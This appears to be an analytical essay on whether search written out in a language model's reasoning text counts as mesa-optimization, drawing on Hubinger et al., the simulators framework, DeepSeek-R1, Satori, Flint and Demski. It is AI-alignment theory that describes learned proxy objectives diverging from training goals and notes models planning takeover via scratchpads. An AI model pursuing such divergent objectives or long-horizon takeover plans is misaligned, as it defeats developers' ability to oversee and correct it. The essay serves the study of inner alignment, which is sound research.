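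Search in generated text sometimes runs partly through the outside world, and it would be odd to call all of that search internal. For example, when a model working as a software agent writes a command, a computer runs it, and if it fails, the error message becomes part of the context. If the model then writes a different command, the option it rejected was an action with real effects. This doesn't apply to a trace in which the model only describes options.

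### The sampler and the opposite goal

In ordinary text-prediction training, the network assigns probabilities to tokens that people have already written, and training adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities. The network generates text only if operators later choose to run it in a sampling loop, a point emphasized in the simulators framework. They could instead use the same network to compare how likely two existing sentences are, and then there would be no loop and no planner. It seems strange for a network to become an optimizer because someone wrote a short program around it.

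Operators also choose how the sampler works, which can affect the result. Suppose that after "too much" the network gives a probability of 0.7 to a token that leads to B and C, and 0.3 to one that leads the planner to choose A. The planner always finds the best trip with greedy decoding, but 70% of the time with plain random sampling. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that evens out the probabilities, from 1 to 2 lowers this to about 60%.

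But the sampler contributes nothing to the judgement that B and C is better. It has no access to the prices, and it would run the same code on any other text. In this example, the preference comes from the network, and the operator determines how closely the loop follows it.

The 2019 paper also doesn't treat a hand-written output step as disqualifying. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training an agent to play chess well with DQN, a method in which a network estimates the value of each available move and ordinary code plays the move with the highest estimate. They say the agent would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. Code would still choose the move. The difference is that the agent's search would be finished before the code ran, while the planner's search has to pass through the sampler at every token. So the argument from the sampler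 adds little to the requirement that a search fit in one pass. It is weaker still for models whose developers run the sampler during training, as they do when they use reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

A second argument, from the simulators framework, is that the same network will also continue a character with the opposite goal. In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves (2023) give the example of a hero in a story. Stories need enemies, so simulating enemies helps the network predict the text even though it harms the hero. They credit janus with the general hypothesis that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill. The travel planner could instead be a saboteur whose prompt asks for the least valuable trip with at least one stop. The right answer would then be C alone, worth 3, and the same weights could generate the search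 that finds it. If the network will simulate both characters, it is hard to see why either goal should be the network's own.

This is a good argument against saying that the network has the character's goal, but a weaker one against saying that it searches. A satellite navigation device searches for a route even though the destination can be any address. Its search is "retargetable" in NicholasKees and janus's sense, and Hubinger's remark about one optimizer having different objectives at different times also allows for this.

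Networks trained as assistants also don't continue text in every character's voice equally readily. Anthropic still describes language models as actors or authors that can simulate a vast range of characters, including the assistant. But developers train the assistant to refuse some goals, so the argument applies better to a network trained only to predict text than to a finished assistant.

People who accept the simulators framework can disagree about whether its characters, and the searches those characters carry out, are inside the network. Bereska and Gavves call a character a *simulacrum* and describe agents as arising "within" the simulator. They also say that mesa-optimization leads to divergent goals for the simulacrum. Their account of mesa-optimization includes divergence from the training objective, whereas the 2019 account by Hubinger and colleagues allows a mesa-optimizer whose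 objective matches the training objective.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest one way a character's search could be internal to the model. They write that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgement, including motives for making one decision rather than another. If so, a network might have to do some planning to predict what a planner would write. They offer this only as a possibility. If it is true, the network would be a mesa-optimizer because of what happens in its activations, whether or not the search in the text counts.

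### Search that programmers wrote

In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues say that the best algorithms of the time for Go, chess and shogi combined hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search with learned heuristics. Their example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose network suggests moves and estimates who is winning while hand-written code selects which lines of play to explore. In a paragraph on "hard-coded optimization", they suggest that building search into a system like this might reduce the benefit of mesa-optimizers, because the learned algorithm would have less optimizing to do.

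Someone who thinks written search is external can extend the argument about AlphaZero's tree search to language models, although Hubinger and colleagues don't. A language model can try out plans in its generated text, so training is less likely to produce a network that tries them out in its activations. For example, a network choosing which stops to make can write "cost 6, too much" about one set and read it back, so it doesn't need to compare eight sets before writing its next word. Search in the text would then substitute for mesa-optimization, as AlphaZero's tree search does.

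A footnote in the paper supports this distinction between built-in and learned search. TreeQN is a game-playing agent whose designers built a tree search into its network. Hubinger and colleagues call it an optimizer "by design" and then imagine a case where training finds a similar algorithm without the designers' help. They make the same comparison with Universal Planning Networks, whose designers built in planning by gradient descent. For them, an optimizer inside a neural network is a product of the base optimizer only if it was learned.

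However, the paper also says that AlphaZero's hard-coded tree search operates "on the level of the learned algorithm". If code that programmers wrote around a network can belong to that level, then perhaps the sampler can too, and the learned algorithm should include the whole loop of network and sampler.

This passage supports the wider boundary less than it seems to. Hubinger and colleagues are applying their distinction between optimization during training and optimization at run time. They count AlphaZero's tree search as run-time optimization but don't call AlphaZero a mesa-optimizer. In the next sentence, they reserve that term for the DQN agent that would have to learn a tree search for itself. This suggests that a system can contain code and still be an optimizer, but that whether it is a mesa-optimizer depends on whether training found the search.

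Whether programmers wrote the search depends on the system. Tree of Thoughts is very close to AlphaZero, since a standard algorithm chooses which of the network's partial solutions to extend. Its outer search is hard-coded by the standard of the 2019 paper, so the view that the search isn't the model's own is most convincing here.

A continuous trace is a different case, because the sampling loop only adds tokens. In hard-coded optimization, as Hubinger and colleagues describe it, the learned algorithm "provides only the objective function". In a continuous trace, the network also provides nearly everything else, and the programmers provide the loop that runs it repeatedly.

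Someone could reply that the repetition matters most, because *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy* says gradient descent has trouble producing loops. But ordinary programs also rely on repetition that their authors didn't write. Chip engineers design a computer's processor to fetch an instruction, carry it out and fetch the next. When a chess program runs, people attribute the search to the program, because the processor's cycle would run a spreadsheet in the same way. The sampling loop is general in the same sense, so calling a continuous trace "hard-coded search" attributes to the loop a procedure that it doesn't contain.

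### A criterion in the prompt

The definition also requires an objective that is "explicitly represented within the system". The travel planner's criterion is explicit, since it is written out in the prompt and in verdicts such as "too much". The difficulty is whether it counts as "within the system".

Two statements in the 2019 paper seem to rule out a mesa-objective that comes from the prompt. In the paper, training rather than a programmer supplies the mesa-objective, and a mesa-objective is "determined entirely by [the mesa-optimizer's] internal workings". The travel planner's criterion seems to meet neither condition, because a user or developer chose it and anyone with access to the prompt can change it by editing a line.

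Mistakes in the prompt also look unlike the failures the paper was written to describe. Suppose a user means to type a budget of 5 but types 50. The planner will recommend all three stops, which cost 9, more than the traveller can afford. The mistake is in the instructions. The paper's *inner alignment* problem concerns a gap between the objective used in training and the one the learned system pursues, and the typing error hasn't created such a gap.

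The phrase about internal workings is weaker evidence than it first appears. In context, Hubinger and colleagues are explaining that once training is over, the learned algorithm's output no longer depends on the base objective. They don't discuss goals that arrive as input. A goal that comes from outside can also become internal. When a driver types a destination into a navigation device, the device stores it and ranks routes by it, so the objective is inside the device even though the driver chose it. A network could do something similar by turning the prompt's numbers into activations and comparing plans with them.

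The LessWrong author's comment about Claude puts the search and the motivation in different places. The model does the ranking in words, but the author says that whether it pursues a goal at all depends on its weights. A prompt can order a model to pursue a goal, and the model may refuse because its developers trained it not to pursue goals like that. The context then contains an explicit objective that does not control what the model does.

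The author also says that goals expressed in words are more like attempts to steer a "fuzzy inference process", which may or may not contain an explicit representation of the end state it aims at. If that is right, the scoring rule in the prompt isn't enough to identify the model's objective, which supports the view that the planner's written objective is external. But training produces the disposition to accept some written goals and refuse others, and that disposition operates inside the network. Someone who uses this remark to place the search outside the model has to accept that much of what determines its goals is inside, whether or not any of it takes the form of an explicit objective.

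Some criteria in a trace do not come from the user. Suppose the prompt says only "Plan a nice day out", and the model writes, "A and C: too much walking. B and C is better." Neither the user nor a programmer specified a limit on walking. The network supplied that standard from what it had learned, and, if the words reflect how the choice was made, the standard ruled out a plan. It resembles the mesa-objective of the 2019 paper much more closely than the budget does. The words "too much walking" are still input to a later pass, so a strict single-pass reading would exclude them. But this objective did not come from a person, so the case for calling it external depends entirely on where one draws the model's boundary.

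## The view that the trained system includes the text it writes

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time, using the same weights at every step, and passes a list of numbers called its *hidden state* from each step to the next. If such a network compared two routes, it might store the length of one at step 10 and read it back at step 12, so that no single step contained the whole comparison. Few people would say this search happened outside the network. Someone who thinks a language model's written search is internal can argue by analogy that the generated text is the model's hidden state. One premise of this argument comes from Hubinger and colleagues' discussion of memory, and others come from later papers on reasoning models, although those papers are about computing power and training methods rather than mesa-optimization.

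### Saved results in the 2019 paper

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a learned algorithm can carry out complex optimization more easily if it is stateful, meaning that it can save information and recall it later. An algorithm that has to finish all its computation before it produces an output has an implicit time limit, and search takes time. Saving intermediate results loosens the limit, so statefulness favours mesa-optimization. Their example is a recurrent network, which can compute over a longer period because it passes activations from one time step to the next.

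The travel planner's "cost 6" is a saved result in this sense. Once the network has written it, later passes can compare 6 with the budget without adding 4 and 2 again.

The example also helps clarify the word "internally". Memory that lasts from one pass to the next mainly helps a search that runs over several passes. If a search had to fit inside one pass to count as internal, it would be hard to see why a recurrent network's memory should make mesa-optimization more likely. So the 2019 definition seems to allow a search spread over several passes, at least when activations carry the results between them.

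Hubinger and colleagues also name neural Turing machines as an architecture that seems more likely to produce mesa-optimizers. A neural Turing machine is a network that learns to write to and read from a separate memory. It resembles a language model more than a recurrent network does in that it stores results in a record that it consults. But the memory holds vectors rather than words, and the network's designers built it into the architecture.

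The passage on statefulness is about what makes optimization easier to learn, and it doesn't settle what counts as part of the learned algorithm. Someone could agree that the context gives a language model a place to store results and still say that the search happens outside the learned algorithm.

### A recurrent update and the sampling loop

A recurrent network's update is

*h*′ = *f*(*h*, *x*)

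where *h* is the hidden state, *x* is the next input and *h*′ is the new hidden state. In the sampling loop, the context *c* and the sampler's random number *r* together fix the next token, so the loop's update is

*c*′ = *F*(*c*, *r*)

Here *F* stands for the network, the sampler and the step that appends the token. The form is the same, with the context as the state and a random number as the input. A message from the user would be another input, like *x*.

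*Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) describes written reasoning similarly. A generated token can encode a partial sum or a loop counter, and the network turns it back into activations at the next step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, describes models that "think" as policies with "dynamically unrolled computational graphs", meaning that the computation is a chain of copies of the same network, with as many copies as the problem requires.

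The sampling loop changes its state far less at each step than a recurrent network can. The loop adds one token and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. A recurrent network can rewrite its whole hidden state at every step, and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits, as much as nearly 4,000 tokens.

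Most tokens also carry much less than 16.6 bits of new information. If the network gives a token a probability of one half and the sampler picks it, the choice adds one bit. With greedy decoding, tokens add no new information, because the prompt and the weights already determine the whole trace. The trace is still useful because it stores finished work, just as writing down 6 saves adding 4 and 2 a second time. The 2019 passage calls this benefit "caching of intermediate results".

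Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent*, explain why one token is a poor substitute for a hidden state. Suppose a program computes the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, but records only whether the latest number is greater than 1,000. It can't compute the next number from that record, so it has to start again. Similarly, a model that outputs only a chess move must work out the board again from the list of moves. If it first writes a description of the board, it can continue from that description. On this account, written reasoning approximates recurrence by spreading across many tokens information that would not fit into one.

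Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten tasks of the kind that separate recurrent networks from ordinary transformers. Without written steps, it scored 48% on deciding whether a count was odd or even, and 0% on seven harder tasks, including reversing a list and sorting. With written steps, it scored 92% on the first task, between 88% and 100% on six of the harder ones, and 56% on multiplication. These results support the comparison with a recurrent network, but they don't show that GPT-4 searched, because none of the tasks requires weighing alternatives. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the comparison depends on the vocabulary, since a network whose only tokens are chess moves cannot write down a description of the board.

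The remaining differences between the generated text and a recurrent network's hidden state are that people can read the text and that chance affects what enters it. Neither seems to settle whether the search happens inside the trained system. If an engineer added random noise to the hidden state, the network's search would become less reliable but would still happen inside the network. The search would also still happen there if researchers learned to decode every number in the hidden state.

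In practice, a language model's context is limited in length, which makes the model more like a recurrent network. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) compares the need to truncate or compact a long context to a recurrent network's need to "learn to forget" because its state has a fixed size.

### Why the text is a complete state

A state is complete if nothing else from the past affects what the system does next. The context meets this test even though the network also caches activations, because a fresh copy of the network can rebuild them from the text, and the sampler would pick the same token given the same random seed. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls the token sequence the "sole persistent information carrier" between passes.

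The network can rebuild all the activations that led to a token from the text up to that point, even though a single token such as "6" doesn't record them. Zhang and colleagues' description of a token as a partial record of the computation that produced it is consistent with this, because it applies to a single token rather than the whole sequence.

Writing a result down can be more useful than rebuilding it. At each layer, a transformer's attention reads what the layer below computed at earlier positions. If a result first appears in layer 79 of an 80-layer network, only layer 80 can use it at the next position. If the network writes the result as a token, all 80 layers can use it in the next pass. A search whose steps depend on one another may therefore need the text even though the cache already contains every intermediate result.

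Even if the text is a complete state of the computation, that doesn't by itself put it inside the model. A chessboard, with a few notes on castling and repeated positions, is a complete state of a game, but it isn't inside either player. The context is more closely tied to the network because the network interprets what it has written. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a function that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, ...). The function could store each number with 10 added and subtract the 10 whenever it reads a number back. A person who saw 15 in the list would misread it, but the function would correctly use it as 5. A stored number's role depends on how the function uses it, and ordinary words in a trace might also have uses that a reader would not guess.

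### Pencil and paper

A person who multiplies two large numbers on paper uses the page much as a language model uses its context. We say that the person did the multiplication, and we don't count the paper as part of the person. By this standard, the text may be a tool that the network uses rather than part of the network.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned this standard in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their best-known example, Inga remembers the address of a museum and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory plays for Inga, so his belief about the address is partly in the notebook. They think a process that would count as cognitive inside the head should also count when part of it happens outside. They count only some of the things a person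 consults as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always carries it, uses it without effort, and trusts what it contains.

The context meets the first two of these conditions better than a notebook does, because every pass receives it as input. It meets the condition about trust less well, because reasoning models often write "wait" and then reject earlier text. However, a planner can reject a plan and still rely on the written record of having considered it.

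Levy and colleagues argue that a person's notes supplement a memory that would exist anyway, while a model has only the tokens. They describe a person whose memory resets every ten seconds, working on a problem written on a whiteboard and able to add one word to the board before each reset. If the person eventually writes the solution, no single ten-second interval contains the reasoning that led to it. It would still be strange to deny that the person solved the problem, or to say that the whiteboard solved it.

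Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject Clark and Chalmers's conclusion in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and in later work. They argue that a causal connection between an object and a thinker doesn't make the object part of the thinking. In their example, a pencil doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 just because it is connected to a mathematician. They also argue that cognition requires representations whose meaning doesn't come from convention, whereas the marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people agreed on how to use them.

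The point about conventional meaning matters less for mesa-optimization than for minds, because the 2019 definition counts even gradient descent as an optimizer and so doesn't require an optimizer to think. Adams and Aizawa could accept that a person and a sheet of paper together carry out a calculation and still deny that the paper is part of a mind.

Their point about causal connection does apply here, so anyone who includes the text in the system needs a better reason than that the network reads it. One reason is that the text holds the candidates and verdicts, so removing it would remove parts of the search. This is a good reason to say that the network and its text carry out the search together, but a mesa-optimizer must also be something that training found. Evolution shaped human brains long before anyone had paper, and it did not select Otto's notebook. Whether training a language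 model selects the loop that contains the text depends on the kind of training.

### Prediction training never runs the sampler

For an existing text *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, gradient descent in ordinary text-prediction training lowers

−Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

The program that trains the network doesn't sample tokens from it. If the network predicts token 400 badly, it still receives the actual token 400 from the training text when it predicts token 401. It therefore never has to continue from its own mistakes, and its score doesn't depend on whether a plan in the text was good.

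This training can still teach a network to write text that looks like search, because some texts record their authors' searches. After training on many worked solutions, a network may propose an approach, point out a problem and try another. But training rewards it for predicting what each author wrote, including plans the author should have rejected. Any search that shaped these texts was the author's, since the network has not yet done any search of its own.

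*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines teaching search from written-out steps. In a competition task that a program could solve by searching, the winning entry's developers computed the possible candidates beforehand and had their model memorize a catalogue of them, instead of teaching it to search. The model's written reasoning then only had to recall and check candidates. The paper concludes that the model acquired "memorization and verification, not search". This is one task, and Gandhi and colleagues did train a network on searches written out as strings. Shen, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *Satori* that most of the evidence for that method comes from simple symbolic tasks.

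### Reward for a whole trace

Reinforcement learning can score a complete trace instead. The training program runs the sampling loop until the model finishes an answer, and a reward *R* measures how good the answer is. The aim is to raise the average reward over all the traces the loop might produce:

*J* = Σ *p*(trace) × *R*(trace)

The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the context before it. To find how *J* changes with the weights, we can use the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

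∇*J* = E[ *R* × Σ ∇ log *p*(*y*ₜ₊₁ | *c*ₜ) ]

where E is the average over traces that the loop generates. Each term in the sum is the change in the weights that would make one of the chosen tokens more likely, and the same *R* multiplies all of them.

Suppose the reward is 1 when the travel planner finds the best trip and 0 otherwise. The trace that ends in "Take B and C" gets a reward of 1, so training makes every step in it more likely, whether or not the step helped. This includes the proposal of A and C, which was a bad plan but led to a useful check. Over many traces, useless steps appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects roughly cancel, while useful checks appear more often in successes.

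In their passage on statefulness, Hubinger and colleagues describe a time limit that applies when all computation must end "when the learned algorithm produces its output". In prediction training, the output is a set of probabilities for one token, so the limit is a single pass. When only the final answer earns a reward, the output that matters to training comes after thousands of passes, and everything before it is intermediate computation. The base optimizer still changes only the weights, but it selects them by how well the whole loop of passes performs, so on this view the learned algorithm is the loop.

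Someone could object that the same formula applies to a robot learning to leave a maze. The reward for reaching the exit also reinforces every turn along the way, including the wrong ones, but that doesn't make the maze part of the robot. Shen and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both describe written reasoning in terms of states and actions, as one would describe the robot in the maze.

The cases differ in how the next state comes about. A robot that turns left finds out something new, such as the position of a wall, because the maze determines what happens. When a planner writes "A and C", its next context is the old one with "A and C" added. Everything in that context comes from the network, apart from the prompt and the sampler's random choices. The training formula alone therefore doesn't show that the text is part of the learned algorithm. The argument also depends on the earlier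 point that the text is the network's own saved state.

### Satori and DeepSeek-R1

Shen and colleagues trained Satori, a model with 7 billion weights, to search within a single trace. They compare it with "two-player" systems, in which a separate model rates the steps, and ask whether one model can "internalize" the search, meaning that no outside model guides it. The search still runs through generated text, so their wording supports the wider boundary, which includes that text, though only as a matter of usage.

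They gave the model three special tokens that can open a reasoning step. The tokens mean continue, check earlier steps, and look for a different solution. Training began with 10,000 demonstrations. For these, one language model generated solutions, another criticized them, and a third chose the best result. After learning to imitate the demonstrations, the model used the format but had trouble generalizing, especially in deciding when to check its work.

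The next stage was reinforcement learning. A long trace earns its main reward only at the end, so Shen and colleagues sometimes restarted the model from an intermediate step of an earlier attempt, including failed ones, and added bonuses for reflection. Most of the improvement came from this stage, and they report that the gains carried over to subjects other than mathematics. They supplied some of the structure of the search by choosing the three kinds of step, and reinforcement learning then shaped when the model used each kind.

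DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went further with a model called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a network trained for text prediction, without demonstrations of reasoning. Half the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, and half on whether the model put its reasoning and its answer in the required places. No part of the reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

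For each question, the training program sampled 16 traces and compared their rewards. The weight for trace *i* was

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers were correct, with a reward of 1 each, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Every token in the correct traces would get a weight of about 1.73, and every token in the wrong ones about −0.58. If all 16 answers were wrong, there would be no difference between them to learn from. The full method also limits the effect of large changes and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

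DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 512 traces in each. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer and contained more passages in which it checked its work or tried alternatives. At one point in training, its use of "wait" in these passages rose suddenly.

These results fit the view that the base optimizer selected a search carried out in the text, but R1-Zero didn't learn to reason from scratch. DeepSeek says the original network had seen a lot of reasoning in its training text and could already produce plausible candidate solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select and improve. The parts of the search may have come from imitation, with reward determining how often and how well the model combined them. That would still satisfy the 2019 account, in which the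 base optimizer can find an algorithm by any route. Higher scores and more frequent checking also don't show how much the written steps contribute to the answer.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within the same trace. DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language when training the later model, R1, and found that this slightly reduced performance. The company attributes the mixing to the original network's training data. We might also expect mixing if the text serves mainly as working memory, since R1-Zero's reward did not depend on the text being readable.

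DeepSeek trained R1 with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while the safety model also scored the reasoning. Under the argument from training, the reasoning is therefore intermediate computation for the helpfulness reward and part of the output for the safety reward. Both rewards were applied to the same network, so training may not imply a clear boundary between intermediate computation and output.

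### What research in 2026 adds

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes reinforcement learning as moving models beyond "passive next-token prediction" toward learning to search and check their work. It also covers *process rewards*, which change how training assigns credit by scoring individual steps, so "cost 6" could earn a reward even if the final trip was bad. A developer who uses them specifies more of the criterion by which the model judges its steps. Other methods control how much computation a model uses on a problem, so the length of the search is trained too.

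Some recent designs move the state out of the text. In *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), the network has extra "thought" positions after each ordinary token, where it takes its own previous hidden state as input instead of a word, without sampling. The last thought state is used to predict the next token and also to process it. A search through these states would be internal, as it would be in any recurrent network.

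*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes an intermediate design. As the network processes a text in chunks, an added component generates thoughts in ordinary language. Another component compresses them into a fixed-size state, which the network adds to its input for the next chunk, so the words themselves never enter the context.

These designs make it hard to say at what point a search stops being internal. If a planner stored "A and C, too much" as a vector, the search would count as internal. If it generated those words and compressed them into a vector before the next step, the search would probably still count. An ordinary trace differs in leaving the words in the context, where the network can read them directly. Other people and programs can also edit the context while the search runs, which is the strongest remaining difference. But a surgeon or a drug can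 affect a brain in the middle of a decision, and we don't conclude that the decision was made outside the brain.

### Networks in other loops

Treating a network and its text as one system does not mean that any network in any loop is a mesa-optimizer. Suppose a programmer makes small random changes to a picture and keeps each change that raises an image classifier's score for "cat". The loop is a search, and the classifier provides its objective. This does not make the classifier a mesa-optimizer, because the programmer wrote the rules for generating and selecting pictures, and the classifier's training never included the loop. Hard-coded tree search around a language model does not qualify either, even if a developer runs it during training, because a programmer wrote its search rules too.

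A continuous trace from a reward-trained model passes both tests, because the network writes and judges the candidates, and training scored the result of the whole process. The trained network must actually run a search, since the ability to run one is not enough. *PENCIL* (2025) describes a construction in which each generated token corresponds to one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. A suitable next-token function in a sampling loop could therefore carry out any search, given enough tokens. If that ability were sufficient, such a system would count as a mesa-optimizer even while it was adding numbers.

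Agents that use tools are harder to classify. A developer might train a software agent by rewarding it for fixing programs, and the training would then include a compiler. The compiler's error messages contain information that the network didn't produce, so the compiler is more like the maze than like working memory. But a single trace can mix these messages with the model's own comparisons of possible fixes, sometimes within a few lines.

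### Characters before and after reward training

The argument from state and the argument from training give different results for a character that runs on a network trained only to predict text, such as a travel planner set up by a prompt. The context is still a complete state, and the network still writes the candidates and verdicts, so the planner may be part of a system that searches. But the base optimizer never scored that system. If a mesa-optimizer must be something the base optimizer found, the planner's search does not make the model a mesa-optimizer.

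The case is stronger for a model trained by reward on whole traces. Its ways of proposing, checking and revising, and the standards it uses to reject candidates, became more likely because they led to rewarded answers. Those standards could also go wrong in the way Hubinger and colleagues feared. Suppose that in training, every trip with three stops went over the budget and every shorter trip stayed within it. A model could earn full reward by writing "three stops, too many" instead of adding up the costs. Given a budget of 9 and the same three stops, it would reject the full trip, which costs exactly 9 and is worth 12, and choose A and B, worth 9. This is the same kind of mistake as an agent heading for red objects when the doors are blue, and it would be visible in the text.

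The same reward-trained model might play a character in a story. The character's goal comes from the prompt and may be one that no developer rewarded. The model's habits of checking and revising could carry over from training, as Satori's did to subjects outside mathematics. On this view, a villain planning a robbery would be using a search procedure that training selected for solving problems, to pursue an objective that the prompt's author supplied.

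## The view that the location of the search does not matter

People who disagree about whether the travel planner's search happens inside the model still agree that its location matters. Several writers would not require the search to be inside the model, and some would not require search at all. Most of them were writing about optimization in general, so their views on the travel planner mostly have to be inferred.

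### Recovering from interference

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint starts with a program that computes the square root of 2 by gradient descent. The program sets an estimate *x* to 1 and repeatedly moves it a little in the direction that lowers (*x*² − 2)². If someone uses a debugger to change the estimate to 3 while the program runs, the next step brings it down to about 2.92, and later steps take it back to 1.414, the answer the program would have given anyway. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after an edit like that.

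Flint calls a system like this an *optimizing system*. It tends to move from a wide range of starting states, the *basin of attraction*, toward a much smaller set of target states, and it still gets there if something disturbs it on the way. A building crew is an optimizing system because it will rebuild a wall that someone knocks down overnight. So is a tree, which can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down. Billiard balls are not, because moving one changes where they come to rest. The square-root program's basin ends at zero. If someone overwrote the estimate with −1, the program would settle on −1.414.

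This definition requires neither a search nor an objective that the system represents. Flint also insists on studying the whole physical system, both what does the optimizing and what it acts on. For a language model, that means drawing the widest of the three boundaries, around the full sampling loop.

An experimenter could test whether the travel planner qualifies by editing its text, without looking inside the network. Suppose the model has written "A and C: cost 6, too much", and the experimenter changes it to "A and C: cost 5, fits". If the model adds up the costs again and still chooses B and C, it has recovered in the same way as the square-root program. If it writes "Take A and C", it isn't robust to that kind of edit, though it might be to others.

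Flint's test can give a different result from the 2019 definition in either direction. A planner that always recovered from changes to its draft would be an optimizing system even if it never compared 7 with 5. One that listed and scored all eight sets of stops, but relied on whatever an editor put into its draft, would be searching but might not be an optimizing system. A single forward pass probably fails the test, since Flint says that a feed-forward network identifying faces is not an optimizing system.

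Flint also argues that the question of which part of a system is the optimizer often has no answer. A person trying to make money needs a working liver, but it would be odd to ask whether the liver is optimizing for income. He says it would be equally odd to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. By that reasoning, nobody needs to decide whether the planner's search belongs to the network or to the text.

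Some systems do divide into parts, however. Flint calls a robot moving a vase *dualistic* because someone can push the vase without stopping the robot, while a small fault in the robot can stop it. The planner divides less neatly. Its network resembles the robot, since scrambling the weights would wreck the planner, and its drafts resemble the vase, since rewording one might not. But the budget is also text, and changing it gives the planner a new target, much as changing a few memory cells would give the robot a new destination.

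### Selection and control

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the 2019 paper. He thinks people use the word "optimizer" for two different things. In *selection*, a process can try and score one option after another, and only the final choice matters. In *control*, there is only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to adjust its course, but it can't fly a second path to see whether it would have been better. The definition by Hubinger and colleagues covers selection but not control, a choice that Demski says "isn't obviously right". The definition would exclude a missile that predicted its target's movements from a model of the world if it chose its course by formula instead of search.

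A system can do both selection and control. A chess program is a controller, because it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching. The travel planner selects among trips, since it can consider A and C and then drop the idea without affecting the traveller or making B and C any worse. But it has only one attempt at writing the text, because each token stays in the context and changes the probabilities of what follows. Demski points out that an efficient search needs this kind of control, because every evaluation uses computation and the search has to choose well which option to evaluate next. The planner does this when it reaches B and C on its third try without working through all eight sets.

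Demski's best attempt at a dividing line is that the end result matters in selection and every step matters in control, though he thinks evolution by natural selection is a counterexample. DeepSeek's training of R1 would fall on both sides of this line, because the written reasoning was like selection under the helpfulness reward, which did not score it, and like control under the safety reward, which did.

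He suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, from the inside and from the outside, though he says he is still somewhat confused. Someone analysing the planner from the inside would read its trace as a list of candidates, while someone outside would count how often its recommended trips are good.

### Equally effective, equally concerning

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argues for a definition of mesa-optimizer that doesn't require search. He uses *mesa-searcher* for a learned system that searches, and *mesa-controller* for any learned system that steers effectively toward an objective, whether by searching, correcting errors like a thermostat, or following memorized strategies. He argues that equally effective mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers are "equally concerning" because their consequences are the same.

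Demski also doubts that anyone can say where search ends and other methods begin. He describes a continuum that starts with brute-force search, followed by heuristic search, methods such as binary search, calculus (which finds an answer without trying options), decision trees, and finally lookup tables.

Four methods at different points on this continuum all give the right answer to the travel problem. A planner could list all eight sets of stops, or try three of them. It could also repeatedly add the affordable stop with the most value per unit of cost. C has 1.5, B about 1.33 and A 1.25, so this rule picks C, then B, spending exactly 5. Or the planner could have memorized "budget of 5: B and C".

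With a budget of 6, the rule still picks C and then B, for a value of 7, and misses the pair A and C, which is worth 8. The planners looked equally effective only because everyone had tried them on one budget. So Demski's claim can be true but hard to apply, and the example supports Hubinger and colleagues' decision to base their definition on internal structure. But the rule would fail at a budget of 6 whether the network wrote out the ratios or computed them in its activations, so the example gives a reason to care about the method but not about where the network carries it out.

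Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that the definition of a mesa-controller includes any highly competent system. Demski responded by excluding systems that are "totally myopic", though he hadn't settled on what that meant. His example of an excluded system is a very good question-answering system that doesn't push the world in any particular direction, even if it is misaligned. The travel planner is hard to classify because it works toward the end of its answer, about thirty tokens ahead, and then stops.

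Demski also considers a definition that requires an explicit objective but not search. The objective matters because a system that represents no goal might learn one harmful habit but has little reason to learn a second that serves the same end. The planner's budget is explicit only in the prompt, so anyone who uses this definition still has to decide whether the prompt is part of the system.

### A gradual scale

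*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a research programme's winter 2022 cohort, discusses step-by-step prompting. It notes that the 2019 definition might technically include an attention layer, which scans many inputs and reweighs them. It concludes that the question of whether transformers "truly" do mesa-optimization is "not meaningful", and that people should ask whether a system can make long-term plans that could end in catastrophe.

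Systems can have this ability to different degrees. The post places a powerful language model with a long context, prompted to "think step by step", near the bottom of its scale. Planning a takeover this way would be hard, but the post doesn't rule it out. A model ranks higher if it writes plans to a scratchpad or database and uses them later. The top of the scale is an AI that simulates large parts of the world and carries out whichever plan does best in simulation.

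On this view, systems are ranked by how far ahead they can plan, regardless of how far from the network the search happens. A travel planner choosing among three stops ranks at the bottom. A model with an external database even ranks above one that keeps everything in a single trace.

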